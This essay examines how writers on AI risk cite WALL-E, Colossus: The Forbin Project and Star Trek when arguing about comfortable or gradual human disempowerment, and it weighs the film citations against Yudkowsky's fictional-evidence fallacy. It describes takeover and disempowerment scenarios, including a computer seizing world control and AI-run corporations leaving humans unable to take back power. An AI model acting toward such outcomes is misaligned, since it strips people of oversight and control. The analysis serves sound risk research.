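# Films and fiction as evidence in arguments about comfortable human disempowerment by AI

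## What is comfortable disempowerment, and which stories stand for it?

Comfortable disempowerment is a condition in which people lose control over the direction of their society but still have everything they need to live well. They could have plenty to eat, plenty to watch and nothing to fear. They might still vote, shop, complain and sign petitions, but none of it would change where their society was heading. The idea is part of the wider debate about what advanced artificial intelligence could do to humanity. Much of that debate is instead about mass death from engineered diseases, cyberattacks or machines that kill.

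Comfortable disempowerment is hard to picture because nothing burns and nobody dies, so writers on AI risk often turn to films and television, such as *WALL-E*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *Star Trek*. These stories are vivid but imprecise. A single scene can show people who have grown weak, whom nobody consults, and who could never get their power back. Viewers have no particular reason to ask which of these is the problem, but the answer matters a great deal to an argument about the real future.

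### Weak, powerless, or powerless for good

Enfeeblement means that people grow mentally or physically weaker, or lose skills, because machines do things for them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes it in a catalogue of ways AI could lead to human extinction. The entry, "Type 2c", covers scenarios in which people lose physical or mental strength "as a result of assistance or interference from AI systems". Even good assistance can do this damage. Critch and Krueger describe AI systems that each serve one person faithfully, but take on so many mental and physical tasks that the person's own capacities waste away.

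The "2" in "Type 2c" marks a hazardous social condition, one that makes a disaster more likely but is not itself the disaster. Here the hazard is that weakened people, running weakened institutions, may mishandle the dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them. Critch and Krueger call enfeeblement a serious risk to the value of human society as it exists now, but their subject is extinction. They deliberately leave out futures in which humans survive without flourishing, partly to avoid an argument about what counts as a bad future. Anyone who cites Type 2c to support a worry about pampered, helpless humans who survive permanently is therefore applying a definition written for extinction risk to a different outcome.

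Disempowerment is a loss of influence. Critch and Krueger distinguish it from enfeeblement by giving economic displacement, in which most people no longer have any power to bid for the survival of their species, a separate entry, Type 2b. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a practical test of whether people have enough influence. People have meaningful agency if they can, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern what AI does. They need not supervise every action or understand every component. This seems right. Almost nobody who drinks tap water could run a treatment plant, but that doesn't disempower them as long as they can remove the people who run it badly. Formal rights are weak evidence of agency, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, people could keep their official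 authority after losing their effective influence.

The test leaves open whose influence counts. Most people today have very little say in where civilisation is going, so "humans decide" is at best a statement about humans taken together. If ten people commanded all the machines and everyone else lived on a generous allowance, humanity as a species would still be in control, but nearly every member would be disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki write H_agency(t) for the degree of human influence at time t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They acknowledge that the scale is uncalibrated and does not specify how influence is spread among people.

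Permanent disempowerment goes further, because nobody then has a realistic way to win the influence back. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as one of three extreme endpoints, alongside human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and say explicitly that it could coincide with survival and material prosperity. Dependence on machines, temporary delegation and a loss of control that later ends do not meet their definition.

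To keep the present state of affairs apart from the outlook, they use a second quantity:

Q_agency = P(people avoid permanent loss of agency | F)

Here F is some hazardous process involving AI, such as a long run of decisions to hand authority to machines. One of the two numbers can be high while the other is low. If a society has handed over nearly everything but could take it all back next year under a law that people can still enforce, H_agency is low and Q_agency is high. If people are firmly in charge today but on a course that will probably strip them of their influence for good, H_agency is high and Q_agency is low, and someone who looked only at present conditions would see nothing wrong. Even a very low Q_agency is still an estimate. Showing that a loss is permanent means explaining why people have no realistic way to regain their influence, which takes more evidence than showing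 that they have lost it.

Two imaginary islands illustrate the differences. On the northern island, the residents are as capable as any people alive. They build boats, teach calculus and keep their own accounts. But their constitution gives every registered business a vote, businesses outnumber residents three to one, and AI systems run most of the businesses. Whenever the AI systems vote together, the residents lose. The residents are disempowered but not enfeebled. If they alone can amend the constitution, they can end the arrangement at the next referendum. If an amendment needs a majority of all votes, including those of the AI systems, their disempowerment is probably permanent.

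On the southern island nobody can cook, add up a bill or mend a pipe, because machines have done these things for generations. Once a year the residents meet and decide whether to keep the machines, change supplier or switch them off, and the machines comply. The residents are badly enfeebled, but they still have final authority over the machines.

The southern island's residents must also be able to bear the consequences of using the switch. Critch and Krueger remark that turning off a malfunctioning system is a fine strategy for simple machines, but that it stops working once AI is so deeply embedded in a function like food distribution that shutting it down is no longer politically viable. If the southern islanders would starve within a month of switching the system off, they don't have a usable off switch. To have one, they need a rival supplier, full granaries, or a few people who still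 know how to farm. The two conditions are therefore separate but related, because a population that has lost enough skill may also have lost its ability to refuse the system.

### No hostile machine required

Comfortable disempowerment differs from the popular story of a machine uprising, in which a computer becomes conscious, turns on its makers and seizes power. Sienicki and Sienicki object that this story includes assumptions that the mechanisms of harm do not require, since a system can have dangerous effects without being conscious or hostile.

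A takeover is an event, whereas enfeeblement and disempowerment are conditions. A hostile machine that won a war against humanity would leave people disempowered overnight, however fit and well educated they were, and it might even keep them comfortable afterwards. Comfortable disempowerment is a distinct worry because people could also reach it without a war, a betrayal or any particular day on which they lost control.

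The danger in that case would be a structural risk, which comes from incentives and the way institutions interact rather than from one faulty or hostile system. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios for Type 2b, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations, companies that run without human managers, to make finance or manufacturing more transparent and efficient. Others do the same in mining and forestry. Eventually the corporations can sustain and expand an economy among themselves, and humans have nothing left to trade that the corporations need. Each corporation might be working as designed, nobody intends any harm, and no single person or body is responsible for the result.

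In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental improvement in AI poses a substantial risk of eventual human disempowerment, even if capabilities never jump suddenly and AI systems never coordinate to seize power. As AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state, human influence over all three could gradually erode. By "disempowered" they mean "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They expect the loss to be effectively irreversible and count it as an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They also argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

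Gradual disempowerment may or may not be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder economic outcome from a harsher one. In *relative* disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, perhaps through shares, government redistribution or a universal basic income, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. Growth is rapid and the usual statistics look very good, which may hide this loss of influence. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic necessities even though the economy is rich on paper. Comfortable disempowerment corresponds to the relative form, and is a condition that the process of gradual disempowerment might lead to. It may be temporary, since Kulveit and colleagues think that with enough loss of influence even basic self-preservation may become unfeasible.

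Kulveit and colleagues argue that comfortable disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if the quality of life never fell below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals of its own choosing. A more cautious objection is that people who cannot defend their comfort keep it only as long as something else supplies it. Sienicki and Sienicki take a more guarded view, treating the loss of agency as existential only if it is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future. They concede that this assessment involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented.

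The dispute over whether events will go this way is easy to confuse with the dispute over whether it would be bad if they did. Someone who cares only about how well people live, and who trusts the supply to continue, could accept the whole forecast and still deny that anything had gone wrong.

### The stories

*WALL-E* (2008) is Andrew Stanton's animated Pixar film about a lonely rubbish-compacting robot on an Earth that humans have abandoned. People arguing about AI draw on its second setting, a starliner whose passengers have grown obese and helpless in hovering chairs while robots serve them and an autopilot steers.

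*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is an American thriller directed by Joseph Sargent and based on a novel by D. F. Jones. In the film, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, takes command of the world and promises humanity peace and plenty under its absolute rule.

Gene Roddenberry's original *Star Trek* (1966 to 1969) is an American television series about a starship crew who visit a different world in most episodes. In several episodes, including "The Return of the Archons", "The Apple" and "I, Mudd" (all 1967), the crew meet machines that rule people, or plan to, while keeping them peaceful or attending to their wants.

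By the definitions above, the three stories show different things. The most noticeable problem in *WALL-E* is enfeeblement. The scientists in *Colossus* keep all their skill but lose their power suddenly and violently, a kind of loss that Kulveit and colleagues set aside. A writer who cites both films together may therefore be referring to two different dangers, and a reader who knows the films may think of a third.

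Critch and Krueger observe that the idea of existential risk from AI first reached a wide public as a science-fiction trope, and that sensational media reports built on such fiction have deterred some academics from the subject. They list association with science fiction among the things that could stop society from dealing with the risk, because people may take a danger less seriously when it reminds them of entertainment. They advised moving past the fiction toward more deliberate and analytical methods.

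Many writers understandably cite these stories, because comfortable disempowerment involves no explosion and no obvious victim, and many people can already picture the hover chairs in *WALL-E*. Does citing the stories clarify the argument about comfortable disempowerment, or replace it with a different one?

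## How do writers on AI risk use WALL-E and similar films?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give *WALL-E* a single clause. It comes near the end of a paragraph about what could follow if AI took over most work, and by then they have already laid out a full chain of causes:

1. Companies replace their workers with AI, and somebody provides for the many people who no longer have jobs.
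2. Society's problems become more complex and fast-moving, AI systems become quicker and cleverer, and people hand over one function after another because it is convenient.
3. Soon the only feasible way to deal with problems that AI has compounded may be to rely on AI even more.
4. AI ends up doing nearly all intellectual work, and eventually physical work as well.
5. People then have little incentive to gain knowledge or practise skills, and may become enfeebled.
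6. Without know-how, or any understanding of how their civilisation works, they depend on AI completely.

They add only at this point that the situation is "not unlike the one depicted in the film WALL-E". They conclude that humanity in this state is neither flourishing nor in effective control.

A reader who has never heard of the film can follow the argument just as well. The argument may still be wrong. Step 5 looks like the weakest step, because people learn plenty of things that nobody needs them to know. For example, people still study chess openings, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. This is a dispute about human motivation, which *WALL-E* can't settle.

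Hendrycks and colleagues explain in a footnote that they usually write for AI researchers, but used imagery, stories and simpler language in this paper to reach a wide audience. The Center for AI Safety, where all three worked, also publishes a shorter web version, which leaves *WALL-E* out of its warning that people risk enfeeblement as they cede control of civilisation to AI. The warning is just as clear without the film, but the passage also leaves out the steps about convenience and incentives. That is a much more serious cut, because a reader can no longer tell why automation would make anyone weaker.

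### Five uses and one test

Writers use films in at least five ways. Some use a film as a label for an idea. Some use it as an illustration, to help readers picture an outcome that the writer has described and defended on other grounds. Others cite a film to show that an outcome is possible, or to show that it would be bad. Still others forecast that the world is heading for what the film depicts. A single citation can serve several of these purposes.

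All five can be tested by deleting the film, putting a plain description in its place where the sentence needs one, and checking whether the text has lost a reason. If it has, the citation fails, because the writer was using something invented to support a claim about the real world. Labels and illustrations should pass easily. Failures are more likely when a film is cited for a claim that an outcome is possible, bad or on its way, because those claims need reasons.

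A text that gives no reasons loses none when the film is removed, so passing this test shows little. The Center for AI Safety once published a list of eight AI risks, which DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk* reposts, perhaps not word for word. Its one-sentence entry on enfeeblement warns that humanity could become disempowered and reliant on machines, as in *WALL-E*, if people hand more and more critical responsibilities to automated systems. Without the film, the sentence is still a conditional claim that doesn't explain why people would hand over so much or why they couldn't take it back. The entry is so short that readers probably remember mostly the film's hover chairs. DailyAI's press summary of the Center's list also uses the film to introduce "societal enfeeblement".

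### Names and pictures

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) explain that people hand mental tasks to AI one at a time, and that although each decision is sensible, together the decisions erode people's skills, confidence and judgement. Grey and Segerie then cautiously compare this to *WALL-E*, suggesting that a reader who has seen it "might find this outcome somewhat represents the humans from that film".

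They cite *WALL-E* early in their discussion and give nearly all of the detail afterward. They argue that people trust chatbots too much because chatbots talk like humans. People who let AI handle their finances, careers and relationships may eventually be unable to tell when its advice is bad, and so depend on it even more. Meanwhile, companies automate hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, and individuals lose the human staff who might have taken their side. None of this argument depends on *WALL-E*, so the citation is acceptable.

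The test misses a problem with Grey and Segerie's definition of enfeeblement. They define it as an erosion of both capabilities and agency, so the term includes disempowerment. WALL-E makes this overlap easy to overlook because its passengers are both enfeebled and disempowered.

Some film references need no defence because they label something that already exists. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) compares the chatbot Xiaoice to *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an operating system. Xiaoice provides companionship to single men and has a valuation of more than $1 billion. A reader can check these facts about Xiaoice without having seen the film.

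Some writers turn the film's title into a term. TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020) describes "Wall-E syndrome", which it says is "not a real thing", as the fear of a future in which oblivious people need technology for even the simplest tasks. In a 2026 opinion piece for the news site GeekWire, Armon Dadgar, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp, uses "WALL-E economy" to describe apps that sell convenience and vice, such as those for social media, food delivery, sports betting and prediction markets. Either writer could have chosen a name that didn't refer to the film.

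In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with turning a vague unease about AI into a recognisable concern by calling it "human enfeeblement", a name that doesn't come from a film. Rousse recounts Russell's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people could gradually lose the knowledge needed to maintain their civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". The image resembles the ship in *WALL-E*, but readers can understand the warning without knowing the film.

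### Showing that it could happen

*The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (2022) fails the test outright because it treats the plot as a record of incidents, and the incidents it cites exist only in the film. It cites WALL-E firing a laser gun aboard the ship as an example of the accidents that armed robots can cause. It also warns that strong emotions might distract working robots from their tasks, because WALL-E's feelings lead him to abandon his rubbish and throw away a plant that humanity needs.

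The paper also takes from the film the lesson that over-reliance on technology could end human life. This is a strange lesson to draw, since the paper itself notes that people have lived aboard the spacecraft for almost 700 years. For the claim that over-reliance can harm mental and physical growth, the paper cites a study by Mesman and colleagues. That support would remain if the film were removed, and the argument would have been stronger if it had relied on the study alone.

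TNW's article is a more mixed case. It embeds a clip from *WALL-E* to illustrate what the syndrome could look like. Its evidence that anything like it is under way comes from ordinary life, where few people still know phone numbers by heart or can recall their appointments without a screen. But later the article asks whether AI might keep people so happy and healthy that they miss the point of no return, and observes that the people in the clip "sure do look happy". The clip is the article's only evidence that people in this condition would be content, and the citation fails because animators made the characters look that way.

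The article objects that history doesn't support this fear, because cars replaced horse-drawn buggies over nearly a century without putting transport workers out of business. But that example is about jobs, and the fear is about losing skills. Hardly anyone today can harness a horse, and the better reply is that hardly anyone needs to. The two sides disagree about whether that reply still works when the lost skill is running a government.

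A critic reviewing a film as a film can't fail the test in the same way, because the film is the subject. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* (2019) examines whether the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* is a good AI, and points out how little evidence the audience gets. Forbin, the scientist, reports that a few hours with the computer's printout have yielded a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of a theory of the expanding universe. Viewers have only those lines as evidence that Colossus knows what it is doing when it takes charge of humanity, and they accept them because the film presents Forbin as trustworthy. Anyone who cited *Colossus* to show that a machine could govern the world competently would be relying on a few lines of dialogue.

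Sienicki and Sienicki argue, without relying on a film, that an organisation could keep the formal right to stop an AI system but find that right increasingly hard to use. They say that stopping the system would be less disruptive if the organisation had independent fallback systems, staff who still had the expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. A sceptic can ask a hospital or a bank whether it has these.

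### Showing that it would be bad

Comfortable disempowerment needs an argument that it is bad more than most disasters do, because everyone in it is safe and well fed. It is also where a film can most easily replace that argument. Hendrycks and colleagues give no argument when they write that humanity in their scenario is not flourishing. They technically pass the test, since removing the film would not remove a reason from their case. But the claim comes straight after they mention *WALL-E*, and a reader who is picturing the film's passengers is unlikely to ask for an argument.

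Dadgar's clearest failure is of this type. He dismisses the idea of taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, by saying that it "couldn't be more WALL-Esque" and calling it "bread and circuses". He gives no other argument against the policy. This matters because a basic income might help keep people comfortable under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. There may well be good objections to it, but resembling a film isn't one of them, and the same comparison would count equally against old-age pensions.

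Russell uses a much older story, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), with more care. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he argues that scientific curiosity isn't natural to people but emerged over thousands of years of culture. He then asks what kind of culture would produce adults who keep their curiosity, autonomy and vigour when machines look after them, and recommends Forster's story as a good exploration of the question. In the story everyone is looked after, nobody has a useful job, and people pass the time listening to one another's lectures. Without it, Russell's claim about curiosity would still stand, and so would the resulting worry that something culture built up could also lapse. He would only lose a vivid description of a life with hardly any purposeful activity. He goes on to call such a life undesirable, but he presents this as his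 own view and doesn't claim that Forster proved it.

Rousse shows how much a writer can say about the badness of the outcome without any story. He thinks Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Losing knowledge and autonomy is serious, but in his view the deeper danger is that people lose the ability to care about anything. He treats caring as a set of skills rather than a feeling, and describes four of them:

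- noticing that something matters before working out whether it is useful
- putting a vague concern into words that other people can act on
- committing to a person or project without a guarantee of success
- coordinating with others by making requests and promises, and repairing things when they go wrong

People keep these skills only by practising them, and Rousse argues that an AI system that settles every ambiguity and picks the best option takes away their chances to practise. A person who lets AI write every difficult letter never has to work out what she wants to say. He thinks the result would be ease and leisure without meaning.

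This argument is philosophical, with no measurements behind it, and a critic could reply that people freed from scheduling meetings would have more time for what they care about. But it is at least specific enough to dispute. We can't use the film to decide between Russell and Rousse, because passengers who have forgotten how to run a ship would look much the same in their chairs as passengers who no longer care where it is going.

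### Claiming that it is on the way

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* mentions *WALL-E* near the start of its discussion of enfeeblement. After describing people too weak to walk and entirely dependent on machines, it says, "This dystopia may be less distant than we think." Its evidence is that many people can barely find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps.

The citation fails as a forecast. Without the film, the sentence would need to describe the dystopia, and the forecast would be that people may soon be too weak to walk. A poor sense of direction does almost nothing to support that, because someone who needs a phone to find the pharmacy still walks there. Citing the film lets readers connect a map app to a hover chair without noticing how different they are.

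The rest of the passage gives much better reasons to expect a loss of control. It argues that AI could keep making the world more complicated while people become less capable, and that rapid change could force competitors to leave more of their important decisions to AI. Neither argument depends on whether people can walk. Hendrycks and colleagues draw heavily on this paper when they discuss evolutionary pressures, but they don't repeat its forecast about *WALL-E* when they describe enfeeblement. Critch and Krueger, who also describe enfeeblement without the film, propose tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and physical health so that people would notice a widespread decline. If a forecast about any of these turned out to be wrong, anyone could see it.

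Dadgar jokingly calls *WALL-E* a "historical documentary from the future" and writes that each year seems to bring its "dark prophecy" closer. Much of his evidence is about the present. He reports that the average American spends around two and a half hours a day on social media, and members of Gen Z about five. He expects AI to make matters worse by helping sellers work out who will pay more, tempting lapsed gamblers back with free bets, and filling social media with endless personalised content that no human had to make. None of this depends on the film, and some of it is alarming. But it supports a forecast of more manipulation and more wasted time, not Dadgar's prophecy that people will trade away everything for comfort, including their free will.

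Dadgar also thinks the plot points to a more optimistic future, because WALL-E defies his programming, imagines a better world and fights for it. This use of the film fails too, at least as encouragement about human agency. As SF Encyclopedia's *WALL-E* entry points out, robots win the fight, and the humans, even the captain, are incidental to it.

The history of smoking, which Dadgar cites in the same article, is a much better reason for hope than WALL-E's rebellion because it really happened. Cigarette companies did their best to hide the harm, but the danger became clear, attitudes changed, governments regulated cigarettes, and far fewer people smoke today. The comparison is reassuring about phones and betting apps but less so about disempowerment, because cigarettes never took over the work of the voters and officials who brought the tobacco companies under control.

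## Why is a story not evidence about the future?

Unlike the fall in smoking, the rebellion in *WALL-E* never happened. Everyone who cites the film knows this, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, thought people still needed a warning against treating films as evidence. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to the entry of that name on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The entry defines the mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for fiction.

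Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, sets out the objection in full. He reports that more than half the time, people respond to the subject of advanced AI by bringing up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Those who defend the habit say that nobody claims the films are true, and that science fiction writers have already given some thought to the future, so their work is a reasonable place to start. Yudkowsky gives several answers, which vary a good deal in strength and concern both evidence and how a conversation goes once somebody has mentioned a film.

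### How much does a film's existence prove?

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. With a film, the observation is simply that the film exists, and a likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is:

L = P(the film exists | the risk is real) / P(the film exists | the risk is not real)

Evidence multiplies the odds of a belief by L, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the belief is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will end up comfortable and powerless, which means odds of 1 to 9. She then hears about *WALL-E*. If Pixar would have made the film whether or not the risk was real, L is 1 and her belief should stay at 10%, however good the film is.

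L may be slightly above 1, because screenwriters read the news and a real danger might be a little more likely to inspire a film than an imaginary one. If L is 1.2, the odds become 1.2 to 9 and her belief rises to about 11.8%. To reach 50%, she would have to think the film was nine times more likely to exist if the risk was real than if it was not.

Many films show machines taking charge, but they aren't independent evidence. As one reader remarks in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, science fiction draws largely on other science fiction. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a probability of 10% to about 41%, but if nine films copy a tenth, all ten together are hardly stronger evidence than one.

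Yudkowsky accepts that an author's choices can provide some evidence, a view he reached after treating a story as evidence himself. In a discussion of an intelligence explosion (a runaway growth in intelligence), someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç was crippled because he had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was arguing as if Tunç were a real person. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict Tunç that way, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's own forecast.

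### Storytellers and forecasters

Yudkowsky argues that even the most diligent science fiction writers are storytellers first, and that a story has different requirements from a forecast. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in a 2002 paper when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct with no warning and no successor. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

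Bostrom used the term "good-story bias" for the tendency to overestimate how likely a future is because it would make a good story. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, such futures will seem more likely than they are because they feel familiar. He suggested correcting for this by giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He offered the bias as a supposition and did not measure its size experimentally.

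Comfortable disempowerment is a very dull kind of catastrophe, so if he was right about the bias, people would tend to underrate it, except to the extent that *WALL-E* has made it familiar. Someone who rejects the film as evidence might therefore even end up more worried than before. But dullness isn't evidence either, because there are so many dull futures that most of them will never happen.

Yudkowsky also cites a 2006 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson on the biases of science fiction. Hanson's post is mostly a quotation from John G. Cramer, a physicist who writes science fiction, plus a wish that somebody would analyse the matter in more detail. Cramer's original essay, in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), concerns stories about nanotechnology, the design of machines and materials atom by atom. He describes several ways in which good storytelling gets in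 the way of accurate prophecy:

- A technology that can do almost anything spoils the suspense.
- The future has to look recognisably like the present, or readers get lost.
- The writer has to follow a small group of people, although real revolutions involve thousands.
- Characters can't be much more intelligent than the person writing them.

The limit on intelligence is a particular handicap for stories about machines that are supposed to outthink everyone, which is another reason not to read much into Tunç. Vinge avoided the problem in *Marooned in Realtime*. He expected technology to advance explosively within a few decades, and Cramer points out that the novel's characters are in suspended animation when the advance happens, so Vinge never has to describe it.

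Cramer adds that science fiction has a bad record of prediction. He knew of no story that had accurately predicted AIDS, junk bonds or Dan Quayle. This is a little unfair, since hardly anyone outside fiction had predicted Quayle either. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay argues more fairly that people remember the successes, such as Arthur C. Clarke's geostationary satellites, and forget the failures, such as space pirates who navigated by slide rule while robots served them rum.

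Hanson's *Biases Of Fiction* draws on a writing teacher's advice to aspiring novelists. The teacher tells one student that his characters are dull because he took them from real life. Hanson concludes from the advice that motives and plans determine more in fiction than in reality, that chance and larger social forces determine less, and that open conflict is more common. Structural risk arises from larger social forces, so a screenwriter who follows the teacher's advice will probably leave it out or represent it as a villain.

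### One line through the future

Yudkowsky argues that even a novelist who wanted to forecast couldn't do it in a story, because a forecast spreads probability over many outcomes and a novelist has to pick one. She can't say "I don't know", even if her characters are ignorant. He parodies a story that keeps the probabilities, in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45% probability.

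A story shows one outcome, so it can't express probabilities, even if the writer chooses the plot at random. Yudkowsky makes this point in reply to a reader who had tried to write a story by the rules of a role-playing game. He explains that an analyst must be able to say that the stock market has a 60% chance of going up and a 40% chance of going down. If the analyst instead rolls a ten-sided die and announces that the market will fall, the probabilities are lost. Pixar's animators likewise had to decide whether the passengers would be fat or thin and whether they would smile.

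A short label such as "WALL-E" then makes all these decisions look like a single idea. The table breaks a simplified film plot of this kind into separate claims, again with invented numbers.

| Claim | Probability if the claims above it are true | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over most work to machines | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They lose the skills to take it back | 0.5 | 0.25 |
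| They stay comfortable for good | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| One central machine runs everything | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| One person rescues everybody | 0.1 | 0.00125 |

The core of the worry is that people will hand over the work and lose the skills. There is a 1 in 4 chance that both happen, and a 1 in 800 chance of the full plot. Someone who asks "Will it be like *WALL-E*?" could mean the core worry, the full plot, or something in between.

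Every detail added to a story makes it less probable as a forecast, but can also make it more convincing. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran on professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher figures, although the second outcome can't occur without the first. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. The analysts were judging a single sentence, whereas a feature film has an hour and a half to supply such reasons.

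Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* recommends separating such a package and asking how anyone knows each detail. He recalls talking to someone captivated by the theory that universes replicate through black holes made by advanced civilisations. An argument that universes replicate for some reason doesn't support the claims about black holes or civilisations. Similarly, evidence that people can't find their way around without a phone might slightly support the claim about lost skills, but it isn't evidence about whether they will stay comfortable or whether one machine will run everything.

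### Refuting the film

People who dismiss the worry by laughing at the film make the opposite error. Suppose a critic proves that the five claims in the table will never all come true together. Ruling out that 1-in-800 case lowers the probability of the core worry from 25% to about 24.9%.

To seriously weaken the argument, she would have to attack a claim it depends on. One such claim is that the comfort lasts, at least for someone worried about *comfortable* disempowerment, because a population that loses its power and then starves has a different problem. The argument doesn't depend on the central machine or the rescue. The rescue actually counts against it, since people who are rescued haven't lost their power for good.

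*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, a forum post, compares the film *Contagion* (2011) with the pandemic that began in late 2019 and takes the differences as a sign that good stories exaggerate. The film-makers hired a scientist known for helping to eradicate smallpox, but the film's virus still kills 25 to 30% of the people it infects, often within 48 hours, and society nearly collapses. The post puts the real death rate for people under 70 at between 0.005% and 1%, and says that deaths usually came at least two weeks after exposure.

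One film and one pandemic can't show much about films in general, and a future virus could be far worse than the last one. But the comparison also shows the danger of dismissing a film's whole scenario because its details are implausible. A viewer in 2011 could have doubted every one of those details and been largely right, but if he had concluded that there would be no global pandemic, he would have been wrong within a decade.

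Yudkowsky warned in a 2006 chapter that reassurances can also be too detailed. Someone might say that people needn't worry about losing control to AI because governments will tax the companies that own it, share out the money, protect the vote, keep people trained and switch off any system that misbehaves. Each item makes the future sound safer, but if all of them are necessary, each is another thing that can go wrong. If seven independent safeguards each have a 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 48%.

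The chapter also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. A government that prepared for the film version of comfortable disempowerment might put an off switch on one central computer and do nothing about thousands of ordinary systems in banks, ministries and warehouses.

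### Who chose the question?

Yudkowsky's essay also describes a mistake people make before they estimate any probability, when they choose which possibility to discuss. He calls the future of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 98 bits to narrow 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities down to four, and a handful more to make one of them nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to find a possibility worth discussing, and anyone who begins with "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" has skipped that step.

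The numbers are rhetorical, since nobody can count the bits in *The Matrix*. The point about order still seems right, and it distinguishes two papers that mention *WALL-E*. Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned the film at the end of their reasoning about enfeeblement, while *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* mentioned it near the start.

A film also affects which questions people think to ask. Yudkowsky says that people who start from *The Matrix* picture a war and ask who will win. He says they forget to ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on its starting conditions. Journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, a question that persuades people largely through the options it offers.

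This complaint applies well to *Colossus*, which is about a struggle between a computer and its makers, but less well to *WALL-E*. People who start with the hover chairs are more likely to ask whether everyone is getting fat and lazy. That question is at least about enfeeblement, but it can keep them from asking who makes the decisions, and a physically fit society could lose control of its government just as thoroughly.

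Yudkowsky thinks that people remember films as though they were history, and so treat them as precedents. Hardly anyone believes that a film is a prophecy, and viewers of *The Terminator* didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. But when he asks someone to suppose that people build a very smart AI, the reply is often, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" To him, the tone of voice is the same as if the person were talking about a nuclear war that had happened on Alpha Centauri.

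Yudkowsky gives a similar account of the Borg, the cold, half-mechanical people of *Star Trek*. Viewers see a few of them and form a category, as they would after seeing a few zebras, and then expect anyone with a brain-computer interface to belong to it. This is his impression from conversations, and he cites no experiment on viewers. But the 2022 case study of *WALL-E* clearly uses the film in the way he describes when it treats the robot's laser fire as an example of what armed robots can do.

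He thinks the most damaging effect is that other people's imaginations stop us from using our own. He quotes Robert Pirsig's story of a student who can't think of anything to write about the town of Bozeman because she is trying to repeat things she has heard and hasn't thought to look for herself.

This may be the least convincing of Yudkowsky's arguments, and it depends the most on how many stories a person knows. A reply in the essay's comments says that people who read no science fiction tend to assume the future will be the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they haven't come across a hundred alternatives. Seeing a hundred films might widen the imagination, even if seeing only one may well narrow it. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, later replied to Yudkowsky that fiction can supply insight but not evidence.

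### A fallacy, or a warning?

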